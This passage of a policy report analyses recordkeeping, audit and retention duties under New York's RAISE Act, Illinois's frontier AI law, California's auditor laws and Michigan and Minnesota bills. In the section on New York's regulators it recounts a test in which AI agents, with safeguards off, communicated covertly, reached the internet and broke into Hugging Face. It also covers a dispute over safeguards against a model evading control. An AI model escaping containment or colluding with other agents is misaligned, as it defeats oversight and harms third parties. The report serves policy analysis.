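The records would still have helped with the first level of reconstruction, which covers the decisions taken. If a model later caused harm, dated test results would have shown what the person who approved its release could have known. Combined with a search of the training data, they might also have helped show whether the test questions were in that data, which can make a model's scores misleading. However, no version of these bills made developers keep a data log.

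The bills also did not say who could read the test records. They gave the Attorney General an express right to the protocol, and SB 1047 and A6453 added a right to the audit report, but none gave a right to the test files. A prosecutor would have needed ordinary investigative powers to get them. The duty to record tests applied only "as and when reasonably possible", which gave a developer some room to explain gaps.

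### Eight days in March 2026

Going by the wording of S6953-B and S8828, New York's wider duties appear to have been in force for about a week. Hochul signed S6953-B on 19 December 2025, and it took effect on the ninetieth day after that, 19 March 2026. On 27 March she signed its replacement, S8828, which immediately moved the original Act's effective date to 1 January 2027 and timed the Act's repeal for the same day.

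In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the New York lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) had told readers to expect enforcement from 90 days after the December signing. The eight-day interval probably does not matter in practice. The duties applied "before deploying" a frontier model, so they would have bound a large developer that released a new model in New York during those eight days. New York's general rule on repeals preserves penalties already incurred, so the Attorney General could in theory sue over such a release. The developer would reply that the new effective date meant the duties had never begun. A court might well agree, since the Governor and the legislature had settled on the replacement months earlier.

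### Why New York changed its text

In the memorandum that accompanied her December signature, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had therefore agreed with the legislature on clarifications, including safety frameworks with standardized criteria and incident reports within 72 hours. She does not object to recordkeeping in the quoted passage.

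It is fair to criticize the test-record duty as unspecific. The bill did not say how expert the "third parties" had to be, and a test that a specialist laboratory could repeat from ten pages of notes might take anyone else a hundred. But legislators could have fixed that by adding one word, as a Michigan bill does by referring to "qualified" third parties. S8828 is less specific about the retention period than the text it replaced.

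The other reason was consistency with California. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the amendments responded to Hochul's concerns by aligning the law with SB 53. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. This argument is strongest where two states require different things of the same document. It is weaker for retention, because a developer can satisfy both states by keeping its files for the longer period. Consistency also did not override every other concern, since New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports.

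The negotiators seem to have dropped the test-record duty without much argument about its merits. Hochul opened with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then bargained for additions. They won the shorter reporting deadline, a new state office and the requirement that frameworks describe "in detail" how a developer handles risk. They lost the coverage test based on computing costs and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Route Fifty does not list retention among the wins or the losses. Most likely, the duty was lost when the negotiators changed the base text, and nobody bargained to restore it.

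Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, called the result "the strongest law in the country", and fellow sponsor Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But Berman and Oberfield wrote that technology companies had pressed hard for changes and that the law did not go substantively further than California's. The sponsors have the better case on incident reporting, but not on recordkeeping, where New York's rule repeats California's wording.

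The change may also limit what New York's new office can do. S8828 lets the office adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. If the office tried to restore the test-record duty by regulation, a developer could point out that the legislature repealed that duty in the same bill that gave the office its powers. The office would have a stronger legal basis for requesting test details after an incident, because the Act expressly lets it require developers to report post-incident information.

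### Whether SB 53 ever had a test-record duty

SB 53 probably never contained a test-record duty. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (MultiState, 2025) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in February 2025 as largely a whistleblower bill, without SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements. He expanded it in July. PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *SB 53*, lists four later Assembly versions, dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

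MultiState's summary of the July text lists requirements for published protocols, transparency reports and incident reports, but no duty to keep test records. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists further amendments that month, which required developers to disclose capability thresholds and document the measures they took when a model passed one. It doesn't mention a duty to keep test records either. Both documents are summaries, so they could have left out a short clause creating that duty.

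The rule for computing clusters reappeared in the 2 September version of the bill. According to an Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), that version would have required cluster operators to obtain information about their customers. The enacted law has no such requirement, so legislators apparently removed it during the bill's last two weeks.

The test-record duty in SB 1047 may not have returned in SB 53 because lawmakers had dropped the liability rules it would have helped enforce. SB 1047 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the state sue for damages. Test records would have been central evidence in such a case. Wiener summed up the new approach in SB 53 as "No liability". New York's amendments likewise removed both the ban on unsafe releases and the test-record duty. Without such a ban, prosecutors have less use for test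 records, although the records could still show whether a developer had misled the public or broken its own framework.

### Bills in Michigan and Minnesota

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) shows that a state can require test records without banning unsafe releases. It would require developers to keep those records and hire an independent auditor every year. Developers releasing a model riskier than any they had released before would also have to publish their reasons and how they made the decision. They could not quietly delete that part of the decision record, because it would be public. State Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025 with support from both parties, but a few weeks later Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) was already doubtful about its prospects.

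Minnesota's two companion bills closely follow the New York text that Hochul signed in December 2025. Sponsors introduced them on 17 and 23 March 2026, just before New York replaced that text. The Minnesota Legislature's official version includes the duty to keep the unredacted protocol while a model is deployed and for five years afterward. The other details come from track.mn's *HF4532*, which relies on an automatically generated summary. According to that summary, the bill would cover anyone who has trained at least one AI model, with no threshold for computing or revenue. That would make it far broader than the New York text, and a student who trained a small model for a course could need a written safety protocol before using it.

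Bills in Michigan and Minnesota lapse when each state's 2025–2026 legislature ends. Minnesota's regular session closed in May 2026, so its bills have in effect failed. Michigan's bills can still pass until the end of December. The table gives each bill's last recorded status, taken from LegiPlex, LegiList's *HB 4668* and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026).

| | Michigan HB 4668 | Minnesota HF 4532 and SF 4509 |
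|---|---|---|
| Who must keep records | Developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for foundation models in the past 12 months, including at least $5 million on one model | Anyone who has trained an AI model |
| Safety plan | Unredacted version of any document the developer redacts, at least five years | Unredacted protocol with dated revisions, deployment plus five years |
| Safety tests | Enough detail for qualified third parties to repeat them, five years | Enough detail for third parties to repeat them, deployment plus five years |
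| Audit report | Yearly audit; unredacted report for at least five years if the auditor redacts it | None listed |
| Staff concerns and responses | Seven years | None listed |
| Maximum penalty for failing to keep test records | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Last recorded status | Passed out of committee on 11 September 2025, referred again on 18 September, still in committee on 19 March 2026 | In committee, with no vote; last action on 7 April 2026, when the Senate bill gained an author |

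## Audit reports and auditor access in Illinois and California

Illinois enacted a yearly independent audit requirement, which New York's legislators had dropped from the RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as having no analog in California or New York. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep the auditor's report for years but does not require anyone to keep the evidence behind it. In September 2026, California left audits of frontier developers voluntary but required auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years.

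### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the results. Illinois does not license these auditors or require developers to change them periodically, and the Act does not stop an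 auditor's staff from taking jobs at a company they have just audited.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted version of everything it has published under the Act. An auditor who asks for those versions will learn whether the developer has kept them, so Illinois is the only one of the three states where an outsider would routinely check compliance with the five-year redaction rule.

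To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, require the auditor to read them on its premises, and impose confidentiality terms. The Act does not specify who decides which materials are reasonably necessary. An auditor who is refused important materials has some leverage, because the report must describe the information the auditor reviewed. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty from a developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required by" the subsection that contains the access right.

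The report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff with the authority to carry them out. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, describe the audit method and the kind of information reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature.

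Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Both offices may also request access to the report, but the developer may redact it then too. Unlike SB 1047 and the first New York text, the Act gives the Attorney General no right to the unredacted report, so the office would have to use ordinary investigative powers to get it. The drafters seem to have expected that the state might obtain unredacted reports, because the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests.

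### What the auditor checks

The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements, redactions and the audit itself. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, but incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would still have a reason to examine how the developer handles incidents, because section 10 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, which must cover incident response.

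Section 10 does not mention training records, so an auditor could ask for them only as evidence of compliance with some other duty. How often that happens depends mostly on what the developer has promised or claimed.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence the auditor would need | Training records involved |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers all ten topics | Published and unredacted framework | None |
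| The developer reviewed risk assessments before release | Assessments, approvals, meeting notes | Decision notes |
| The developer applied its framework to every frontier model | List of training runs with their computing totals | Configurations and computing logs |
| The developer ran its safety tests when the framework required them | Test dates and results | Checkpoints or their identifiers, if the framework requires tests during training |
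| The developer published a report for each substantially modified model | History of changes since the last release | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning logs |
| The developer secured its unreleased weights | Access logs for stored weights | A list of checkpoints, but not their contents |
| The developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk were not misleading | Whatever supports each statement | Data logs, filters or reward definitions, if the statement concerns training |

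Suppose a framework commits the developer to repeat its biological-weapons tests each time a training run's computing increases fourfold. To check this, the auditor needs a log of the run's computing over time and proof of which checkpoint the developer tested on which date. If the framework instead promises tests "at appropriate stages", a signed approval and a test report may be enough.

A developer's public claims about training could give its auditor more access. For example, a developer that says it removed dangerous laboratory protocols from its pretraining data has made a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An auditor could check that statement against the data log, or against the filter's code and a sample of the removed data. But because of the good-faith exemption, the auditor might settle for an engineer's explanation of how the filter worked. If a developer never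 mentions its training data, the auditor has no such reason to examine it.

An audit would not cover every training run in depth. Under the Act, the auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially" complied and whether any deviations were material, and auditors usually test a sample of cases. The Act also requires published transparency-report summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but this requirement does not cover the underlying files.

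State Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had introduced a separate bill with stricter duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required a developer's plan to be capable of preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk and barred developers from releasing models that pose such a risk. An auditor applying that standard would have needed test data, and perhaps checkpoints, to judge whether the model was dangerous. Under the enacted law, the auditor can report full compliance after checking only that the developer followed its own procedures.

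The timing of the audit also limits what the auditor can examine. If a training run ends in February 2028 and the auditor arrives in October, the developer may already have deleted most of the checkpoints. The Act seems to give access only to existing materials and not to require the developer to preserve them for the audit, since section 10 has two express retention duties and neither covers this material. An auditor could still argue that deleting material needed for the audit defeats the right of access.

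### What the developer must keep

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of each audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". SB 1047 and the earlier New York texts set a similar period, but they tied most of their retention duties to a particular model, while the Illinois audit covers a whole company for a year.

The words "a frontier model" could therefore mean either a model the audit covered or any of the developer's frontier models. Suppose an auditor reports in November 2028 on a developer with one model on the market, and the developer releases a second model in 2030 and withdraws the first in March 2031. Under the first reading, the developer may discard the report in March 2036, five years after the withdrawal. Under the second, the five years start only when the developer has no frontier models on the market, which may never happen for a successful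 company. Reports take up little storage, so a cautious developer would keep them all. The Act is also unclear about a company that uses its models only in-house, because such models never count as deployed.

The five-year redaction rule also covers audit reports in Illinois, because the developer publishes them to comply with section 10. The rule adds little beyond the duty to describe and justify each redaction, since the developer must already keep the whole report for the longer period.

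The Act does not require developers to keep records of their tests. In the earlier example of the pathogen test, an auditor would probably ask to read the 90-page assessment to check the two-paragraph summary in the transparency report. The auditor might then learn about the more dangerous mid-training checkpoint. But the Act would let the developer delete the assessment after the audit. If it did, an investigator in 2032 would have the auditor's description of the tests, in as much detail as the auditor chose to include.

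The Act does not expressly require anyone to keep auditors' working papers, meaning the notes, copies and calculations behind an audit's conclusions. It mentions them only in the public-records exemption, which covers an auditor's "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" if they come into the state's possession. The legislature therefore knew that such papers would exist and might matter.

The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" might fill part of this gap. The phrase comes from financial auditing, where the standards require auditors to document their evidence and keep the file for at least five years. An Illinois court could hold that AI auditors must do the same. But the Act also lets the developer forbid copying and retention, and an auditor bound by such terms could keep only a list of what it read and a brief account of its conclusions. That list would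 still show that a particular record existed on a particular date, even if the developer later destroyed the record.

Illinois can impose penalties as large as New York's on a developer that fails to have the audit performed, but its penalty clause does not mention discarding the report. The Attorney General could argue that the words "as required by subsection (d)" include the retention duty in that subsection, but a developer that commissioned a proper audit and later lost the report did have an audit performed.

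A federal standard could replace the Illinois duties. The Act directs the Emergency Management Agency to designate federal laws, rules or guidance with equivalent incident-reporting and audit requirements. A developer that opts in to a designated standard counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets that standard. The conditions for designation do not include a retention period. If a designated standard required audits but did not require anyone to keep the reports, a developer could argue that the Illinois retention duty no longer applied to it.

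### California's ten-year rule for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 creates a state designation for expert verifiers. Neither requires frontier developers to be audited.

AB 1405 has the longest retention period in any of these laws. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system or model to comply with state law. A registered auditor must keep two things for at least ten years:

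- any information it gave the audited company under the law, including the report;
- any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of the audit's results.

The second item covers the evidence that Illinois leaves out. If an auditor concluded that a developer had tested a model before release, the auditor would have to keep the documents supporting that conclusion, such as dated test results. It would not have to keep checkpoints or data logs unless its conclusions depended on them. The law exempts licensed accountants who follow their professional standards from its detailed rules on reports and independence, but not from the ten-year rule.

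California's auditors must also list the limits of their work, including any "material gaps in the evidence" or in the access they had. If a developer had deleted a data log that the auditor requested, the auditor would have to report this if the gap was material. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

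It is unclear whether the ten-year rule would apply to an Illinois audit. "State law" in a California statute most naturally means California law, and auditors must tell the agency which California laws they audit under. But a developer will probably use the same framework in both states, so an auditor reviewing it for Illinois may also be assessing controls needed to comply with SB 53. In that case, the auditor would have to keep its evidence for ten years even though Illinois does not require it. An auditor could try to avoid the rule by citing a clause under which AB 1405 does not affect audits required by another statute that takes effect earlier. The Illinois audit duty begins a year before California's registry, but "another statute" may mean only a California one.

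If both laws applied, they could conflict in practice. California would require the auditor to keep supporting documents, and Illinois would allow the developer to forbid the auditor from copying them. The developer and the auditor could solve this by agreeing that the developer will store a sealed set for ten years, though it is unclear whether an auditor "retains" documents that the audited company holds.

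SB 813 adds much less. Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. These organizations must report every year on their methods, funding and governance. If they redact a report, they must keep the redacted information for five years. This rule uses the same words as SB 53's, but it covers information about the verifier rather than about a model. The agency must also consider a verifier's failure to maintain "adequate documentation" when it decides whether to withdraw the designation.

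An earlier version of SB 813 went further on records. Private bodies would have certified developers and kept documents related to their work for ten years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 bill. That version would also have given developers of certified models a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognized standard is only relevant evidence, not conclusive. A developer still has some reason to keep an audit's supporting documents, since it may want to rely on them in court.

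Legislators also narrowed what SB 813 means by an audit. An earlier version defined a covered audit as one that checks whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version covers checks of internal controls, processes and systems, and AB 1405 uses the same definition. A verifier that only tests whether a model can help make a weapon may therefore not be performing a covered audit, and the ten-year rule may not apply to its results, which are the records that most directly show what the model did.

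### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of these laws have mostly argued for public trust and safety rather than better records. At the signing of SB 315, Didech said governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by "building safeguards", the Daily Herald reported. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, argued that AI models need more oversight as the public learns about their risks, according to CIO Dive.

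Audits are useful as a source of records mainly because they change what a company keeps during the year. A developer that expects an auditor to ask whether it tested a model before release has a reason to save the dated results. If it cannot produce them, the auditor may report a material deviation, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days. The developer can redact trade secrets but cannot redact a finding because it is embarrassing. The finding could also lead the Attorney General to seek a penalty for breaking the framework. This incentive exists even without a retention clause, and it could work much sooner than a duty that an investigator checks only after a disaster. However, it ends when the auditor signs the report, and it covers only the records the auditor is likely to want.

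Industry groups have opposed even California's lighter approach. The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2025 to oppose AB 1405, a bill that would register auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The objections to Illinois's mandatory audit are stronger because developers there cannot decline it.

Finding enough qualified auditors is a practical difficulty. People who understand frontier training well mostly work for the developers, or for a small number of testing organizations that may have business ties to them. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer. California also bars a registered auditor from assigning staff who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Supporters can reply that there are very few large frontier developers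 to audit, that Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing and the first audits, and that firms may contract with experts. The Illinois audit is probably feasible, mainly because it is an audit of controls. An accounting firm can check whether the right person signed an approval without understanding reinforcement learning. The shortage would be a much more serious obstacle if Illinois required auditors to examine reward definitions or re-run part of the training.

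Auditor access also creates a security risk, because anyone who reads a developer's unredacted files could leak them. To reduce this risk, the Act allows on-site review and limits on copying. These protections are reasonable for model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, but they may leave the developer with the only complete set of evidence. Legislators could have required the developer to keep, under its own security, everything it showed the auditor, which would have preserved the evidence without giving any outsider a copy.

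The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The ban on payment tied to results and the duty to disclose conflicts of interest help, but they do not remove that incentive. Financial auditing has the same weakness, yet company auditors are still useful, partly because regulators inspect their files. Illinois has no such inspection. California will be able to investigate complaints about registered auditors, and the ten-year rule should mean it has files to examine.

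A further objection is that the developer writes the framework it is audited against. The penalty for breaking a framework already discourages specific promises, and an annual audit gives the developer another reason to avoid them. However, the auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, whatever the framework contains, and can criticize a company whose staff cannot show how they reached a decision. How well this works will depend on what auditors accept as an adequate control. If they expect developers to keep a data log and a dated record of each change to a training run, large developers will have a reason to keep both, even though no statute mentions either.

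## What regulators and developers have done so far

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so evidence of practice up to December 2026 comes from New York's preparations and California's first year under SB 53. New York's officials have concentrated on registration and filing deadlines. The RAISE Act lets them write rules, so they could ask for more, but it is debatable whether those rules could cover training records.

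### New York's oversight office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul announced the office in early 2026 as part of a wider program on digital safety, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

On 21 September Governor Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director of New York's new AI oversight office, making him its first full-time employee. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Gilman had led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Department staff who specialize in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow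 Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* put the state's budget for implementing the law at $10.4 million.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November for large frontier developers to file the ownership and contact disclosure that the Act requires. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the portal is behind a login and that the state's announcement named no registrants. Outsiders should eventually learn who has registered, because section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of large developers that have filed.

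The department has also issued guidance on deadlines. Large developers must send a summary of their internal-use risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. The first full quarter under the Act ends on 31 March 2027, so the summary for that quarter is due by 30 April. Under the guidance, a 24-hour alert to the police or another authority does not replace the 72-hour incident report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

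No published account of this guidance mentions training records or any duty to keep the assessments behind the summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts a July 2026 incident that shows why this omission matters. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If something similar happened in New York in February 2027, the developer's risk assessment might run to hundreds of pages. DIGIT would receive a summary by the end of April, and the developer could then delete the assessment.

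Narayan proposes that New York share these confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The Act already lets the office send them to other government bodies. Sharing would give more agencies copies, which they might keep longer than the developer keeps its own files, but every copy would still be a summary.

The National Law Review advises developers to keep an "evidence file" of evaluations, mitigation records, approvals and support for public statements. It also recommends recording when staff learned the relevant facts of an incident, who assessed it and when they decided to report it. The Act does not require the file, but a company that followed this advice would have most of what an investigator needs to reconstruct its safety decisions.

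A new research center at Binghamton University, part of New York's state university system, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers. The center has $55 million in donations and capital. The Act does not give it access to developers' internal files, so its reviewers will have to work from the published framework unless a company volunteers more.

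### The Attorney General's AI unit

New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, which was still hiring.

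The article does not mention recordkeeping among the unit's tasks, but the unit may matter more for records than DIGIT does because the Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation. An early demand could stop a developer from deleting checkpoints that no AI statute requires it to keep.

The unit can send an early demand only if it learns of a problem early, most likely from an employee. In September the Attorney General's office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers with information about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reported. An engineer could use it to report that a company was about to delete the logs of a model under suspicion, and would depend on New York's general labor law for protection.

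### Whether DIGIT could require training records

Section 1429 of the Act, as printed in the New York State Senate bill, authorizes the office to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples, which are expressly not exhaustive, are information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

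Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's authority "broad". Coverage of the September and November announcements mentions no proposed rule. New York's ordinary procedure allows at least 60 days for public comment, so a rule proposed in December 2026 could take effect by 1 January only if the office used its emergency procedure.

How far the power extends depends on what a rule would ask for.

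| Possible rule | Best basis in the Act | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Define when the five-year redaction period starts, and require the complete original document | First sentence of section 1429, implementing section 1421(5) | Strong |
| Keep each internal-use assessment for some years after sending the summary | First sentence, implementing section 1422(2) | Moderate |
| After a critical safety incident, report the model's training stages and the checkpoints that still exist | Second sentence, first listed example | Strong |
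| Report the same information for every new frontier model | Second sentence, general words | Moderate |
| Keep data logs, reward definitions and selected checkpoints from every training run | Either sentence, by implication | Weak |

The last rule would help reconstruction most, but its main weakness is the Act's wording. The Act uses "retain" for redacted information and separate words for publishing, transmitting and reporting. Section 1429 uses only "reporting or publication", so a developer could argue that the legislature gave the office power over what companies disclose but not over what they store.

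The office can reasonably answer that a company cannot report information it has deleted, so a power to require reports may include a limited power to require the underlying records. This argument works well for a specific report. If a rule required every developer to describe the sequence of its training stages, the office could also require it to keep the log that supports the description. The argument would hardly justify requiring developers to store hundreds of checkpoints in case somebody wanted to test them later.

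A developer could also object that the phrase "may consider" only lets the office study new requirements and recommend them to the legislature. That reading seems too narrow, because the section is headed "Rulemaking authority" and the Act separately requires the office to recommend amendments in its annual report.

The stronger objection comes from New York's constitutional law. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The court considered, among other things, whether the agency was filling in details or making rules without legislative guidance, and whether legislators had tried and failed to settle the question. Lawmakers passed a test-record duty and then repealed it, which would count against a rule restoring that duty. They never voted on training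 records, so a developer could not cite a rejection there, but a rule on a subject the Act never mentions looks more like new policy than detail.

DIGIT could avoid much of this dispute by writing its rule as a duty to report. For example, it could require each developer to submit, within 30 days of releasing a frontier model, a dated list of the training stages, the datasets first used in each, the changes to reward definitions and the checkpoints it has kept. The list would be a few pages long and could contain trade secrets, so the office would have to keep it confidential. The Act's public-records exemption lists incident reports and internal-use assessments, so a new kind of report might need its own rule or exemption.

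A reporting duty would also be easier to enforce than a storage duty. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", and a document required by a valid rule arguably qualifies. No listed penalty covers a failure to store information, including redacted information.

DIGIT could also use the disclosure statement to ask how long a developer keeps checkpoints, data logs and decision notes. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", in a form the office prescribes. The question would not make anyone keep these records, but the state would know what to expect before an investigation begins, and the office can fine a developer that does not correct false information. A developer could object that the contents listed for the statement concern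 ownership and contacts. That objection has some force, though disclosing a retention policy is much less demanding than handing over the records themselves.

The New York Department of Financial Services' approach to cybersecurity suggests that it takes documentation seriously. Its cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, Part 500, already requires records that would let a company reconstruct material financial transactions, and companies must keep them for at least five years. In September 2026 the department wrote to the companies it regulates about their risk assessments. It expects documentation that links each risk to a control and justifies any risk the company accepts, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments*. The department said the letter created no new obligations, but companies should expect examiners to apply it.

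The department licenses and examines banks and insurers, and can ask to see their files on a routine visit. The RAISE Act provides for registration and filings but has no equivalent examination clause, so guidance from DIGIT about good documentation would carry less weight than the same guidance to a bank.

### California's first year

California's Office of Emergency Services has been responsible for receiving incident reports and internal-use summaries since 1 January 2026. SB 53 does not require it to publish anything about incidents until its first annual report, due from 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must begin a similar report on whistleblower complaints then. During its first year, the statute therefore gave the public no way to see which developers had reported incidents.

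The Hugging Face attack shows how little outsiders can infer about whether an incident had to be reported, or was. Nobody died or was injured, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only under the part of the definition that covers models deceiving their developers to escape monitoring. That part excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' hidden communication was deception and whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report, the law keeps it confidential.

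The best-known public allegation of non-compliance also concerned OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or evading control, and that the company had not applied them. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

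The dispute was about what the framework meant and what the evidence showed about the model's autonomy. To resolve it, an investigator would want the autonomy tests, any earlier drafts of the disputed wording and the notes of whoever approved the release. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to keep any of these. A data log or checkpoints would have helped less, unless the investigator wanted to rerun the autonomy tests on the version that was released.

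### What developers disclose about training

Developers usually publish their transparency reports as system cards or model cards. The table covers one card from each of four large developers. Only Anthropic's dates from after SB 53 took effect. The other three are from 2025 and show what those companies disclosed before the law, so cards for their later models may contain more.

| Document | Training data | Stages and rewards |
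|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026) | Public web pages up to a stated date, private data from third parties, contractors' work, data from consenting users, synthetic data | Pretraining, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with human and AI feedback |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro model card (November 2025) | Web documents, code, images, audio and video, plus licensed, user and synthetic data | Pretraining, then instruction examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning |
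| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card (August 2025) | Public internet data, partners' data, and material from users, trainers and researchers | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, with a few specific rewards described |
| xAI, Grok 4 model card (August 2025) | Public internet data, and data from third parties, users, contractors and internal generation | Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and rewards from people, automatic checks and other models |

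All four descriptions of the data are general enough to fit almost any large model. A reader could not tell from them whether a particular website or laboratory protocol was in the training set, when the developer added it, or how many times the model was trained on it.

OpenAI's card is more specific about a few rewards. It says the company scored responses for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and used the score as a reward signal. Someone investigating how GPT-5 behaves with users would still need the scoring instructions, the weight of this score relative to the others, and the dates on which engineers changed either.

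The passages on training are short summaries with no redactions, so the five-year redaction rule does not require developers to keep the information underlying them. There is no sign that any of the developers was trying to avoid the rule.

Promises to keep records are rarer. In its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a policy on severe risks, OpenAI commits to documenting reports to its internal Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. These records would help an investigator recover the decisions behind a release. But the commitment has no retention period and covers only what reaches the group, so the records might not include a change to a reward definition midway through training.

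Anthropic aims to go further. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, published in February 2026 with a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out a plan to keep comprehensive, centralized records of its critical AI development activities. The company intends to use AI systems to search those records for signs of security threats and misconduct by insiders, including AI models. The records could also show who changed a training run and when. But the roadmap describes targets, not firm commitments, and is part of the company's voluntary policy, not its SB 53 compliance framework.

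A company may keep far more than its published documents disclose. Engineers need checkpoints, code versions and logs to resume interrupted runs and find bugs, so it would be surprising if any of these four developers had deleted everything. But outsiders cannot tell which files are kept, for how long, or whether anyone has agreed not to delete them.

New York's law alone is unlikely to produce a fuller account. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York does require more detail in the framework, but on the same topics, so a developer could comply without describing training data or rewards.

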